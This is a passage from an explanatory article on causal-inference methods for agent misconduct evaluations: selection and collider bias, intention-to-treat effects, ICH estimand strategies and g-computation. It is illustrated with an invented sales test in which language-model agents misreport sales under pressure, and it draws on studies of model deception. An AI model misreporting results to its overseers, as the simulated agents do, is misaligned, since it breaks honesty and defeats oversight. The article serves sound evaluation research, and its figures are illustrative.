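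The cause was the same as with matching on later pressure. The endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. The researchers could see this imbalance because they had asked participants about their politics beforehand, but an imbalance in an unrecorded U would go unnoticed.

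Montgomery and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber that resembles a multi-period agent test. In each round, citizens chose whether to contribute to a common pot, and an authority chose whom to penalise. The original analysis controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds, to keep the estimated effects from running entirely through past behaviour. It also dropped groups in which the authority had targeted a contributor while someone else had failed to contribute. The experimental conditions affected both earlier behaviour and which groups were dropped. With neither step, giving citizens less information under a salaried authority had an estimated effect of −0.575 (standard error 0.369), not statistically distinguishable from zero. With both, the estimate was −0.719 (standard error 0.347), significant at the 5% level. Lagged controls alone changed the estimate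 little, and most of the change came from dropping groups. Lagged controls bias estimates less in some settings than in the invented test, but an analyst can't tell from the adjusted estimates which kind of setting applies.

It also doesn't help to test whether the treatment changed the variable and proceed if the test finds no effect. As Montgomery and colleagues point out, failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none, and individual effects can cancel out in the average.

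Some evaluations of language models apply a similar filter by counting only problems that the model originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan studied this filter in tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. In these tests, the tester edits a step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. On arithmetic tasks, a program could supply the right answer after any edit, so Pan and Pan scored all the cases and compared the result with the filtered score. For GLM-5.3, with 1,000 problems, the filter raised the score by 7.4 percentage points, and it raised the score in all four model deployments they tried.

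They attribute 42.8% of the GLM-5.3 gap to differences between problems with more and fewer operations, and leave the rest unexplained. Their causal model also includes a collider route, in which a correct answer can come from either the written reasoning or a shortcut. But their detector found no shortcut use in the main runs, so although the 7.4 points show how much selection can change a score, they don't show that a collider caused the change.

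### Runs that end early

Even if an analyst avoids all these filters, the test itself may filter the runs. If head office in the invented test dismissed every agent that misreported in the first quarter, only the honest runs would reach the second, and comparing all the second-quarter data would give a difference of +4.4 points. If head office instead dismissed every agent that reported honestly, because honest reports admitted missed targets, the survivors would misreport in 39.7% of hard-target runs and 47.3% of easy-target runs. The difference would then be −7.6 points, even though the agents follow the same rules in both cases and only the dismissal policy has changed.

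Partial detection filters runs in the same way, but less strongly. Suppose head office catches and dismisses half of the first-quarter misreporters. Prone runs then make up 42.3% of the survivors under the hard target and 44.1% under the easy one. If all survivors then faced the same pressure, the hard target would seem to reduce misreports by 0.7 percentage points. This bias grows as detection improves, so a stricter monitor could make a hard target look beneficial.

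Bankruptcy causes the same problem whenever the agent's conduct affects the firm's survival. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes a related problem in financial tests of language models, which often leave out companies that failed or left the stock exchange and so overstate performance. In a misconduct test, leaving out bankrupt runs can bias the results in either direction. The surviving runs will include too many cheating agents if false sales kept some firms alive, or too few if scandals bankrupted them.

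Experiments with people face a similar problem. Montgomery and colleagues cite a study that built websites for randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. Delegates with websites were less likely to be renominated, so any analysis of their election results covers only those who were. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino senders and 70.5% of those from white senders. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were, which is possible only for officials who replied. If some officials answered only white senders, and did so curtly, their replies would lower the average friendliness towards white senders and hide part of the discrimination.

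Dividing misconduct at each step by the number of runs still going seems a fair way to allow for early endings. This rate is called a hazard, the chance of an event at a given step among runs in which it has not yet happened. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses it for a test modelled on the marshmallow experiments with children. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits for a larger reward or takes a smaller one now, which ends the run. Agents took the early reward in 17.6% of 84,540 runs across eight models.

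A hazard describes when events happen, but it can change over time either because behaviour changes or because the mix of remaining runs changes. A variant of the invented sales test isolates the second cause. It has three quarters, the first-quarter rules apply in each, and the first misreport ends the run. Each agent's tendency to misreport stays the same throughout.

| Quarter (invented variant) | Easy target: prone share of remaining runs | Misreport rate | Hard target: prone share of remaining runs | Misreport rate | Difference |
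|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 40.0 points |
| 2 | 35.7% | 24.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% | 32.4 points |
| 3 | 23.6% | 19.4% | 3.8% | 51.5% | 32.1 points |

Prone runs leave early, and they leave faster under the hard target. This is why the rates fall even though agents don't grow more honest with experience, and why the difference shrinks even though they don't get used to the hard target. Only the first-quarter difference compares groups that the coin toss made alike.

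The same process may explain part of a finding by Bogdanov and colleagues. Among agents that took the reward in the first six steps, 42.6% gave impulse or craving as the reason, compared with 16.0% of those that took it in the last six. Impulse was the dominant reason in models whose claims were concentrated early, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, so later claims came more from other models. The drop may therefore partly reflect which models were still waiting, rather than a change in each agent's reasons as it waited. The study's hazard regression adjusts for recorded differences of this kind by including model family and experimental condition, but it cannot adjust for unrecorded differences between runs of one model.

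Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance what outcome to assign to a run that ends before the second report, so that every run they started stays in the comparison.

### Judging a step with its consequences in view

The way evaluators measure conduct can also introduce selection. In the invented test, they check each report against the ledger, so later events don't affect whether it counts as false. In many real tests, including *LH-DECEPTION*, a language model reads the finished run, including later events, and decides which steps were deceptive or harmful.

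He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, warn against this practice when the purpose is to find out which step caused an outcome. They studied agents that search a code repository for the files needed to fix a reported problem. For them, the effect of a step is the difference in the expected final outcome if the agent had taken action a′ instead of a at step t, given the history before t:

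E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | history before step t].

Later actions do not belong in that history, because the step may have caused them. A judge that reads them is conditioning on the step's consequences, much like an analyst who matches the invented runs on later pressure.

He et al. tested whether a judge model blames a different step when it can see what came after the step it is scoring. They kept the model and its instructions the same and varied only what it could see. In 59 of 70 runs, seeing the later steps moved the blame to a later step, and in another 10 it made no difference. The average shift was more than half the length of the run. The shift appeared with all three judge models tried on a common set of 23 runs, at between 39% and 53% of the run's length.

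When the main judge had the full record, 90% of its verdicts fell on steps that opened or revealed a file the agent was looking for, although only 41% of steps did so. He and colleagues conclude that such judges pick out steps relevant to the subject of the task, and that relevance differs from causal contribution.

The experiment shows that hindsight changes the verdict, but it cannot show that the verdict without hindsight is right. He and colleagues tried to establish which steps mattered by resuming runs from 190 points and comparing the outcomes, but none of the 190 estimated effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The cause of the shift is also less certain than its size. They describe it as collider bias, but a judge that gives more weight to the end of a long text would produce a similar shift.

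Their argument for using only the earlier history is that, once the full history is fixed, only random sampling in the model decides the next action, like a small coin toss. This requires the sampling noise to be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, a condition that matters for misconduct tests. A persistent server irregularity, which U might be, would break it.

If a model reads each finished run and labels the agent as honest or prone to cheat, the label is an unreliable substitute for U because it depends on the first report, later pressure and the second report, all of which the initial target can change. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes the same problem in training simulated customers. If annotators label a customer "easily frustrated" after reading a whole support conversation, the label partly reflects how the support agent behaved.

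Measuring the agent's disposition before assigning the target avoids that problem, but the measurement itself can change how the agent reacts to the target. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in experiments on people in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A sales agent that has just answered twenty questions about honesty still has them in its context when it receives the target. Asking the questions in a separate run keeps them out of that context, but it can measure only what the two runs have in common, not an irregularity peculiar to one of them.

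## What does comparing runs by their original assignment show?

The misleading comparisons all grouped runs by something that happened after the coin toss. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this because it compares all runs by their original assignment. The name comes from medicine, where statisticians group patients by the treatment they were meant to receive, even if some stopped taking it.

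In the first quarter of the invented sales test, the agent misreported in 700 of 1,000 runs under the hard target and 300 of 1,000 under the easy one, an effect of +40.0 percentage points. In the second quarter, the counts were 376 and 340, an effect of +3.6 points.

### Why the coin toss is enough

Because the coin toss is unrelated to a run's potential outcomes, M2(1) and M2(0), the difference between the two groups' averages identifies the total effect of the target:

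E[M2 | Z = 1] − E[M2 | Z = 0] = E[M2(1)] − E[M2(0)].

This equation holds even if runs diverge after the toss. The agent's first report, head office's reaction and any luck along the way all contribute to M2(1), and the analyst doesn't need to record any of them. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues write in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) that when no data are missing, a trial can estimate this effect "under essentially no assumptions".

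Each run has to stay in the group the coin toss gave it, even if the agent never opened the message stating the target. Deleting single periods from a run can undo the randomisation, just as deleting whole runs can. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline for drug trials, gives the same warning about dropping some of a patient's measurements because they seem irrelevant or hard to interpret.

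### The effect belongs to the agent and the environment together

In the invented test, the hard target affects the second report only through later pressure, which is high in 38% of hard-target runs and 20% of easy-target runs. High pressure adds 20 points to the chance of a misreport in every run, so the 18-point gap produces 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 points. The 38% combines two sources:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.38.

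Under the hard target, the agent's first report is honest at a rate of 0.30 and false at a rate of 0.70. The simulation then sets the chances of high pressure after each kind of report, 0.80 and 0.20. If the evaluator changes only the simulation, the effect changes even though the agent is the same.

| Chance of high later pressure under the hard target (invented) | Hard-target runs with high pressure | Effect on second-quarter misreports |
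|---|---|---|
| 80% after honesty, 20% after a misreport | 38% | +3.6 points |
| 20% after honesty, 80% after a misreport | 62% | +8.4 points |
| 20% whatever the agent reported | 20% | 0 |

Under the easy target, the chance of high pressure is 20% in all three versions. The first version could describe a head office that believes false reports, and the second a head office that suspects them. In the third, the target has no effect on second-quarter misreports, even though high pressure makes a misreport 20 percentage points more likely. The total effect of the target can therefore be small even when pressure has a large effect on misreports.

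Drug trials face this problem when patients in one group later take more of an additional medicine than patients in the other. *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use of post-randomization concomitant* (2026) describes an intention-to-treat analysis as intervening only on the initial treatment, which patients remain free to stop. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for experiments in which people talk with an AI system. Standard designs identify the effect of assigning someone to a kind of conversation, not the effect of the conversation itself.

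Researchers often call the estimated effect of assignment "biased towards the null" when many patients abandon their assigned treatment. Hernán and colleagues object that the estimate is unbiased for the effect of assignment, and that critics are assuming a different estimand without saying so. In the simulated sales test, +3.6 points is the correct effect of assigning the hard target. A company would want this total effect if it planned to use the agent under a head office that reacts as the simulated one does. If its head office reacted differently, the total effect could be quite different.

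### Which outcome to compare

The analyst also has to choose which outcome to count. Each outcome in the rows below allows a valid intention-to-treat comparison because every run has a value for it.

| Outcome (invented data) | Hard target | Easy target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport by the end of quarter 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | +40.0 points |
| Any misreport by the end of quarter 2 | 79.8% | 49.8% | +30.0 points |
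| Misreport in quarter 2 | 37.6% | 34.0% | +3.6 points |
| Average number of misreports per run | 1.08 | 0.64 | +0.44 |
| Average number of honest quarters before the first misreport | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.70 |

"Any misconduct" is a suitable measure for a rule that an agent must never break, but its value depends on how long the test runs. If the sales test continued for many quarters, nearly every run under either target would eventually contain a misreport, and the difference between the targets would shrink towards zero. Counting misconduct only up to a stated date, such as the end of the first quarter, makes the measure comparable between studies.

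A total count includes repeat violations, but a few runs with many violations can dominate the average. The count also depends on what the test counts as one act, as with the repeated attempts at one task in *LH-DECEPTION*.

The last row of the table measures the time to the first misreport by counting honest quarters in every run, up to the limit of two. Averaging only over runs that misreported would be a mistake, because the target affects which runs misreport.

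Severity should also be averaged over all runs in each assigned group, with an honest report counted as zero. Suppose a false second-quarter report overstates sales by 10 units under low pressure and by 30 under high pressure. The average overstatement is then 7.1 units per run under the hard target and 5.4 under the easy one, an increase of 31%. The number of second-quarter misreports rises by only 11%, so an evaluator who only counted false reports would miss most of the increase in overstatement.

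Effects in one data set ranged from +3.6 to +40 points, so an evaluator who chose the outcome afterwards could report a small effect or a large one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers define the estimand before they collect data, because choosing among several effects after seeing the results raises the risk of a false positive.

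### Intercurrent events and the ICH strategies

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that drug regulators in the United States, Europe and China have adopted. Its E9(R1) addendum defines intercurrent events as events after treatment begins that affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements. A rise in later pressure affects how an evaluator interprets the second report. If head office dismisses the agent, there is no second report to interpret. If a server crash destroys a finished report, the report existed but the evaluator failed to keep it. ICH treats that as missing data, which the analysis has to deal with, whereas intercurrent events have to be addressed in the estimand.

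Zhang's review counted intercurrent events as a fifth attribute of an estimand. Hernán and colleagues read the guideline as having four attributes (population, treatment, outcome and summary), plus five strategies for handling these events. The table applies those strategies to the sales test.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In the invented sales test |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result whether or not the patient took extra medicine | Use the second report whatever the later pressure |
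| Hypothetical | Ask what would have happened without the extra medicine | Ask what the agent would have reported if later pressure had been low |
| Composite variable | Count death as a treatment failure | Count dismissal for cheating as misconduct |
| While on treatment | Measure symptoms until the patient dies | Count misreports until dismissal |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who could tolerate the drug | Study runs that would reach the second quarter under either target |

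The treatment policy strategy, applied to later pressure, gives the intention-to-treat effect. According to *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), some statisticians think this strategy, unlike the others, can cover events nobody listed in advance. That would be useful in long agent runs, where evaluators can't foresee everything an agent might do.

A hypothetical strategy needs an exact scenario. ICH points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medicine is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If later pressure had been low" is just as ambiguous, because the evaluator might have lowered the target or the agent might have sold enough to meet it.

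Hernán and colleagues criticise several of the strategies. They argue that "while on treatment" describes what to do with the data but leaves the causal question unstated. This objection applies fully in a simulation, because counting misreports until dismissal doesn't establish whether a target that gets agents dismissed sooner has made them behave better. They also argue that some hypothetical scenarios involve interventions nobody could carry out, such as making patients continue a drug despite serious side effects. That objection has less force in a simulation, where an evaluator can set later pressure directly.

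### Runs that end early

In the invented variant where head office dismisses every agent that misreports in the first quarter, 300 runs reach the second quarter under the hard target and 700 under the easy one. The apparent effect of the target depends on how the analyst treats the runs that ended in dismissal.

| Comparison (invented variant) | Hard target | Easy target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
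| Second-quarter misreports among surviving runs | 32.7% | 28.3% | +4.4 points |
| Second-quarter misreports, with dismissed runs counted as having none | 9.8% | 19.8% | −10.0 points |
| Dismissed, or misreported in the second quarter | 79.8% | 49.8% | +30.0 points |
| Second-quarter misreports among runs that would survive under either target | 32.7% | 20.7% | +12.0 points |

The survivor comparison mixes the target's effect with selection. The other three all have a causal meaning, but they describe very different things.

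**Counting to a fixed horizon.** The second row counts dismissed runs as zero, which is accurate because a dismissed agent files no false second report. The hard target seems to prevent misconduct only because it leads to more dismissals. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* (Janvin, Young and colleagues, 2023) discusses the reverse problem in a blood-pressure trial. Intensive treatment increased the average number of acute kidney injuries but also reduced deaths, so the extra injuries might have occurred only because patients lived longer. Likewise, an agent that avoids bankruptcy has more periods in which it can cheat.

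One alternative Janvin and colleagues list is the average number of events divided by the average time survived. In the invented variant, this gives 0.61 misreports per quarter worked under the hard target and 0.29 under the easy one. With this ratio, a target no longer looks good just because it leads to dismissals, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether the target changed the number of misreports or the time worked.

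The third row uses a composite outcome that counts dismissal itself as misconduct. This is reasonable here because head office dismisses agents only for misreporting. If it dismissed agents that honestly admitted missing the target, the composite would count their honesty as misconduct. ICH similarly says that any score assigned to a patient for an intercurrent event should meaningfully reflect how the patient fared.

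The fourth row uses principal stratification to restrict the comparison to runs that would survive under both targets. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed this method in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* because standard adjustments for post-treatment variables do not estimate causal effects. It sorts cases by what would happen under each treatment. In the sales test, a run might survive under both targets, only the easy one, only the hard one, or neither. The target can't change which of these four groups a run belongs to, so a comparison within one group is causal.

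*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) shows how much this can matter with a hypothetical drug trial. The drug raises quality of life by 200 among patients who would survive with or without it. But it also saves patients who were very ill, which lowers the average among survivors. That average is 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears harmful when only survivors are compared.

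Nobody can observe which group a run belongs to. The 20.7% in the table comes from knowing the invented rules and assuming that a hard target never makes an agent honest when it would have misreported under an easy one. Under that assumption, every run that survives the hard target would also survive the easy one. An analyst who made the same assumption but saw only the data would know that about 300 of the 700 surviving easy-target runs belong to the group, but not which 300. Those runs might include none of the 198 second-quarter misreports or all of them, so the effect could lie anywhere between −33.3 and +32.7 points.

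*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the corresponding assumption about a telecare service for patients, which plausibly never reduces survival. This assumption is harder to defend for agents. GPT-4o deceived less often at the critical pressure level in *LH-DECEPTION*, which suggests that strong pressure may sometimes prevent misconduct. Random sampling in the model is another complication, because it may partly determine which group a run belongs to.

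Statisticians disagree about whether the approach is worth the trouble. Hernán and colleagues say that effects in such groups aren't directly relevant to decision makers, who can't tell which patients are in each group. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised the same objection to studying a vaccine's effect among people who would catch HIV whether or not they were vaccinated. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had used this kind of effect as the primary estimand in a landmark trial of a vaccine thought less likely to prevent infection. An evaluator has a weaker case for studying such effects, because a company can't deploy only the runs that would have stayed honest under either target.

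### How many runs the comparison needs

Small total effects take many runs to detect. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p₁ and p₀ are the true misreport rates under the two targets, the number of runs needed under each target is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

With rates of 37.6% and 34.0%, the formula gives a required sample of about 2,800 runs per target. With the 1,000 runs per target in the invented batch, a test would detect the effect only about 39% of the time. The 40-point effect in the first quarter would need only about 21 runs per target by the same formula.

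These figures count runs because the coin toss assigned targets to runs. Steps within a run share a history, a target and any unrecorded difference such as U, so treating them as independent exaggerates the precision of the results. With m steps per run and a correlation of ρ between steps of the same run, the variance of an average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent steps. For example, 20 runs of 50 steps (1,000 in total) with a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 93 independent steps. When Sawarni and colleagues divide their data into five parts to fit prediction models, they keep all the decision points from a run in the same part.

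Runs are also grouped by scenario. An evaluator might write 20 fictional companies and run each many times under both targets. Comparing targets within each company removes overall differences in misreporting between companies, but the target's effect may still vary between them. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate of the average effect for companies of that kind, based on these 20, has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, no matter how many times each is run. Detecting a 3.6-point average effect with 80% power would take about 60 companies, even with unlimited runs. If each company had only one target, the company would be the unit of assignment, and repeated runs could not separate the target's effect from the company's.

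### Why report it first

An evaluator should report the intention-to-treat effect first because it depends least on assumptions about what happened during the run. If a more elaborate analysis gives a different result, readers can then look for the added assumption or change of estimand that explains the difference.

ICH recommends reporting such an estimate alongside how often intercurrent events occurred in each group. In the sales test, the evaluator would report the 3.6-point effect and the shares of runs that later faced high pressure, 38% and 20%. A reader could then see that the hard target changed later pressure in only a minority of runs.

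This matters most when the evaluator hopes to find no effect. ICH cautions that in trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, later events can make the groups look alike for reasons unrelated to the treatments. Similarly, if the simulation had evened out the pressure by the second quarter, a developer could not treat a near-zero effect of the initial target as proof that the agent resists pressure.

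The total effect alone can't separate the influence of later pressure from any lasting influence of the first target, or show how the agent would respond if the evaluator set the second quarter's pressure directly. Medical statisticians sometimes use random assignment as an instrument: they divide its effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment people received. In the sales test, dividing 3.6 points by 0.18 gives 20 points, which equals the effect of high later pressure. This works only because, in this invented example, the first target affects the second report solely through later pressure. In a real test, the division would wrongly attribute any direct effect of the first false report to later pressure.

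## How does g-computation recover the effect of the first pressure with later pressure held fixed?

G-computation estimates whether the initial target has an effect of its own when later pressure is held fixed, which random assignment alone could not settle. It predicts the outcome within each history, then averages these predictions over the histories that the chosen treatments would produce. This requires a record of whatever determined the later pressure.

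James Robins, a physician, introduced g-computation in a 1986 paper on workers exposed to hazards over many years. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) recounts that he had co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale. When he testified in compensation cases, he regularly had to say whether a workplace chemical had probably caused an illness or death. Most biostatisticians then held that only randomised trials could establish causes, but it would have been unethical to randomise people to harmful chemicals.

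Robins was trying to solve a problem called the healthy worker survivor effect. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Those with the longest exposure are therefore often the healthiest, so a harmful chemical can look harmless. In one of his examples, rubber workers were exposed to formaldehyde. Eye irritation led some sensitive workers to leave, and lung cancer forced out others. Whether someone was still employed determined their later exposure and was also a sign of their health. The first report has a similar role in the invented sales test.

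### Adjusting for the first report or leaving it out

The first report creates treatment-confounder feedback, as the CD4 count does in early HIV care. The 2025 *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the same feedback in rheumatoid arthritis, where a patient's disability predicts both methotrexate treatment and survival, and methotrexate reduces disability.

As the invented runs showed, leaving out the first report biases the estimated effect of later pressure, while matching on it introduces collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that matching can also remove part of the effect under study. In a real test, a first lie might directly make a second one more likely, and an analyst comparing runs with the same first report would miss that part of the target's effect.

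G-computation uses the first report but lets it vary as it naturally would under each target, and fixes only the later pressure.

### The formula and its derivation

The average second-quarter misreport rate, if the evaluator set the initial target to z and later pressure to p in every run, is

E[M2(z, p)] = Σₘ E[M2 | Z = z, M1 = m, P2 = p] × Pr(M1 = m | Z = z).

The sum has one term for honest first reports (m = 0) and one for misreports (m = 1). For each term, the analyst takes the misreport rate among runs with target z, that first report and the fixed level of later pressure, then multiplies it by the share of all runs with target z that had that first report. This share includes runs that met the other level of later pressure.

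The derivation takes two steps. The coin toss is unrelated to a run's potential outcomes, so the average of M2(z, p) over all runs equals its average over the runs assigned target z. Splitting those runs by first report gives

E[M2(z, p)] = Σₘ E[M2(z, p) | Z = z, M1 = m] × Pr(M1 = m | Z = z).

This expression still contains outcomes that nobody observed, because some runs with target z and first report m met a pressure other than p. The second step relies on sequential exchangeability, the condition that, given the recorded history, each period's treatment is unrelated to the outcomes the run would have had. Runs that met pressure p can then represent every run with the same target and first report:

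E[M2(z, p) | Z = z, M1 = m] = E[M2 | Z = z, M1 = m, P2 = p].

Using the right-hand side requires two more conditions, positivity and consistency. Positivity means that runs in every such group have some chance of pressure p, since otherwise there would be no runs to average. *Causal Inference* defines consistency to mean that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment actually received, so in a run with target z and pressure p, M2 equals M2(z, p).

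Feng and colleagues explain how the first two conditions can fail in medicine. Sequential exchangeability fails when doctors act on an impression of frailty they never record. Positivity fails when a protocol always prescribes dialysis above a certain creatinine level, leaving no untreated patients above it. In the sales test, positivity would fail if head office always applied high pressure after an honest report under the hard target. The formula would then need a misreport rate for a group with no runs.

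Robins viewed a two-period study of this kind as five trials. In the first, a coin toss decides the initial treatment. The other four take place later, one within each combination of first treatment and intermediate result. Chance decides the second treatment in each, though the odds may differ between combinations. In the invented test, each combination of target and first report contains a small trial of high against low pressure, and all four show an effect of 20 percentage points.

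The analyst doesn't need to record U, the hidden difference between runs, because U affects later pressure only through the first report. If U also affected later pressure directly, runs with the same target and first report would not be comparable. Whether language-model agents meet these conditions is a separate question.

### The calculation for the invented runs

The formula gives the same answer for both targets.

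| Later pressure, set by the evaluator (invented data) | Hard initial target | Easy initial target |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 × 10/60 + 0.7 × 200/560 = 30% | 0.7 × 136/560 + 0.3 × 104/240 = 30% |
| High | 0.3 × 88/240 + 0.7 × 78/140 = 50% | 0.7 × 62/140 + 0.3 × 38/60 = 50% |

The initial target has no effect on second-quarter misreports when later pressure is fixed at either level. High later pressure raises them by 20 points under either target. Both results match the rules of the invented test.

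The simple comparison of low-pressure runs gave a hard-target rate of 33.9% because it combined the same two groups in the wrong proportions. Runs that misreported in the first quarter make up 90.3% of the hard-target runs that faced low pressure, but only 70% of all hard-target runs. The correct share is 70%, because all hard-target runs would have been in the comparison if the evaluator had imposed low pressure on every run.

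The averaging also removes the collider bias. Among runs with the same first report, the hard-target group has a smaller share of prone runs, which produced the spurious 7.6-point difference. But more hard-target runs misreport at first, and prone runs are common among those that do. The overall prone share is 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.7 × 64.3% = 50% under the hard target and 0.7 × 35.7% + 0.3 × 83.3% = 50% under the easy one, as expected when a coin toss assigns the target.

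The separate rates in the formula need not be causal effects. Richardson and Rotnitzky make this point about the formaldehyde study, where the total has a causal interpretation but neither part of the formula does. In the sales test, the rate among honest runs differs between targets only because of selection.

A variant of the invented test shows what happens when the first report has a direct effect. Suppose a first-quarter misreport adds 10 points to the chance of another in the second quarter. With later pressure fixed at low, the formula gives

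- hard target: 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.7 × 45.7% = 37%
- easy target: 0.7 × 24.3% + 0.3 × 53.3% = 33%

The hard target now has a true effect of 4 points, because it raises the first-quarter misreporting rate by 40 points and each of those misreports adds 10 points. Matching runs on their first report would still give an estimate of −7.6 points, which has the wrong sign.

These figures are averages, and results from a real batch of runs would vary around them. With 1,000 runs per target, the estimated effect of the initial target at low pressure would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Half of the variance in the hard-target estimate comes from the 60 runs that reported honestly and still met low pressure. Adding runs with that history would improve the estimate more than adding runs with the more common one.

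### Tests with many periods

In the two-quarter test, four histories can precede the later pressure. A ten-quarter test with yes-or-no reports and two pressure levels would have 262,144 possible histories before the last quarter's pressure, far too many to tabulate. Real histories also contain sales figures, messages and account balances. Analysts therefore replace the table with statistical models, an approach called the parametric g-formula.

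Let Y be the final outcome, and let L_t be the recorded state of a run just before the evaluator or simulation sets pressure P_t. This state would include the agent's earlier reports. The formula for a chosen sequence of pressures p is

E[Y(p)] = Σ E[Y | all states, pressures p] × Πₜ Pr(L_t | earlier states, earlier pressures in p),

where the sum covers every possible sequence of states. The formula contains no term for how the original simulation chose its pressures, because the analyst now sets them. In practice, a computer estimates the sum by simulation:

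1. Fit a model that predicts each period's state from the earlier states and pressures, and another that predicts the outcome from the full history.
2. Start a simulated run, set its first pressure to the chosen value and draw the next state from the model.
3. Continue to the end, setting the chosen pressure in every period and feeding each simulated state into the next prediction.
4. Average the predicted outcome over many simulated runs, repeat the procedure for a second sequence of pressures, and subtract.
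5. Draw a new sample of whole runs from the original data with replacement, refit every model and repeat the simulation. The variation across several hundred such samples, known as a bootstrap, gives a standard error.

The bootstrap has to resample whole runs because periods from the same run are not independent. Simulating more runs in steps 2 to 4 reduces random simulation error but adds no evidence about the agent beyond what the original runs provide.

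A second version, iterated regression, works backwards from the final outcome and avoids modelling the states. For the hard target and low later pressure, the analyst first uses the 620 hard-target runs that met low pressure to predict the second report from the first. The predictions are 16.7% after an honest report and 35.7% after a misreport. The analyst then assigns these predictions to all 1,000 hard-target runs, including the 380 that met high pressure, and the average is again 30%. In a longer test, the analyst would regress the predictions on the history one period earlier and repeat back to the start. This version needs only a predicted average at each stage, whereas the simulation needs a model of everything in the state that influences later pressure or misconduct.

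Evaluators do not seem to have used g-computation in misconduct tests yet. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use language models to help with the analysis rather than studying the models' behavior. They estimate how much time proposed changes in hospital procedure would save. No patient has experienced the changes, so positivity fails and their effects can't be estimated from the records alone. An expert, or a language model that reads the patient's notes, judges how a change would affect the events it directly targets. Statistical models then simulate the rest of the hospital stay. In a study of eleven proposed changes at one hospital, the language models' estimates agreed closely with those of human experts. An evaluator studying an untried level of pressure has a better option because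 they can run the agent under it.

### The g-null paradox

When a treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome, ordinary models can make it impossible for the parametric g-formula to return zero. Robins and Wasserman described this weakness in 1997. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021) explain in *Revisiting the g-null paradox* that it arises when the g-formula identifies the outcome and earlier treatment affects a later confounder.

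The invented test shows where the contradiction comes from. The additive regression described earlier reproduced all eight second-quarter misreport rates. At low pressure, combining it with the first-quarter rates gives a predicted misreport rate of

0.243 − 0.076z + 0.190 × Pr(M1 = 1 | Z = z).

Moving from the easy target (z = 0) to the hard one (z = 1) directly subtracts 7.6 points. It also raises the first-quarter misreport rate by 40 points, which adds 0.40 × 19.0 = 7.6 points. The two changes cancel, so the formula correctly gives 30% for both targets.

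Suppose the evaluator asks about a still harder target, z = 2, and the analyst extends the fitted models to it. A logistic curve, the usual model for a yes-or-no event, predicts first-quarter misreports in 92.7% of runs. The formula then predicts second-quarter misreports in 26.7% of runs at low pressure, although the true rate would still be 30%. Collecting runs at z = 2 and refitting would not remove this error in general, because a straight line can't cancel an S-shaped curve at every level of z.

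McGrath and colleagues give the general version of this argument. The prediction can be the same for every treatment level only if the confounder doesn't predict the outcome or the earlier treatment doesn't affect the confounder, and either condition would rule out the feedback that made g-computation necessary. With only two treatment levels, the terms can cancel as they do above, but only if the coefficients match exactly. As the number of runs grows, random error shrinks while the bias remains, so a test based on such models will eventually indicate an effect that does not exist.

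McGrath and colleagues show that the same contradiction also arises when only the later treatment has an effect, as in the sales test.

They also simulated studies of 10,000 people each to see how large the bias could become. The true treatment effect was zero, and the outcome averaged 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. With a continuous treatment and the largest number of periods they tried (K = 10), models that summarized the confounder's history by its average gave a bias of 50.4, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Models with a separate term for each past value gave a smaller bias of −13.5, and 73% of the intervals contained the true value. With a two-level treatment and the same flexible models, the bias was −1.05, and 94% of the intervals contained the true value.

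Earlier simulations by other researchers found little or no harm from the paradox, so the harm depends on the setting. An evaluator who uses two levels of pressure and few periods is at less risk than one who varies a sales target continuously over many quarters. McGrath and colleagues recommend avoiding overly simple models and trying several specifications. An evaluator can also simulate runs in which pressure follows its original pattern and check whether they reproduce the real misconduct rates, which in the sales test were 37.6% under the hard target and 34.0% under the easy one.

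### Weighting the runs

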